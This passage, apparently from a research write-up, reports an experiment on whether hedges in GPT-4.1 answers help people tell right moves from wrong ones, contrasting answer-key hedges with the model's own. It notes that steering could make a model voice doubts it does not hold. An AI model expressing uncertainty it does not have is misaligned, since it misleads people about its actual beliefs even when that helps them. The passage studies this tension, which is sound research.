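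Without hedges, participants accepted right moves 21.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Hedges from the answer key raised this difference to 37.3 points. With the system's own hedges, the difference was 10.0 points, although the decline from 21.5 was not statistically significant. The experiment used recorded conversations and hedges that the researchers wrote, so people might respond differently to a steered model in a live task.

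Helping readers is also a different goal from honesty. The hedges that helped most were based on the answer key, regardless of what GPT-4.1 believed. Hedges based on the model's own reported uncertainty were closer to an honest report, but they didn't reliably help. Steering with a good correctness probe could likewise make readers better at rejecting errors while the model expresses doubts it doesn't have.
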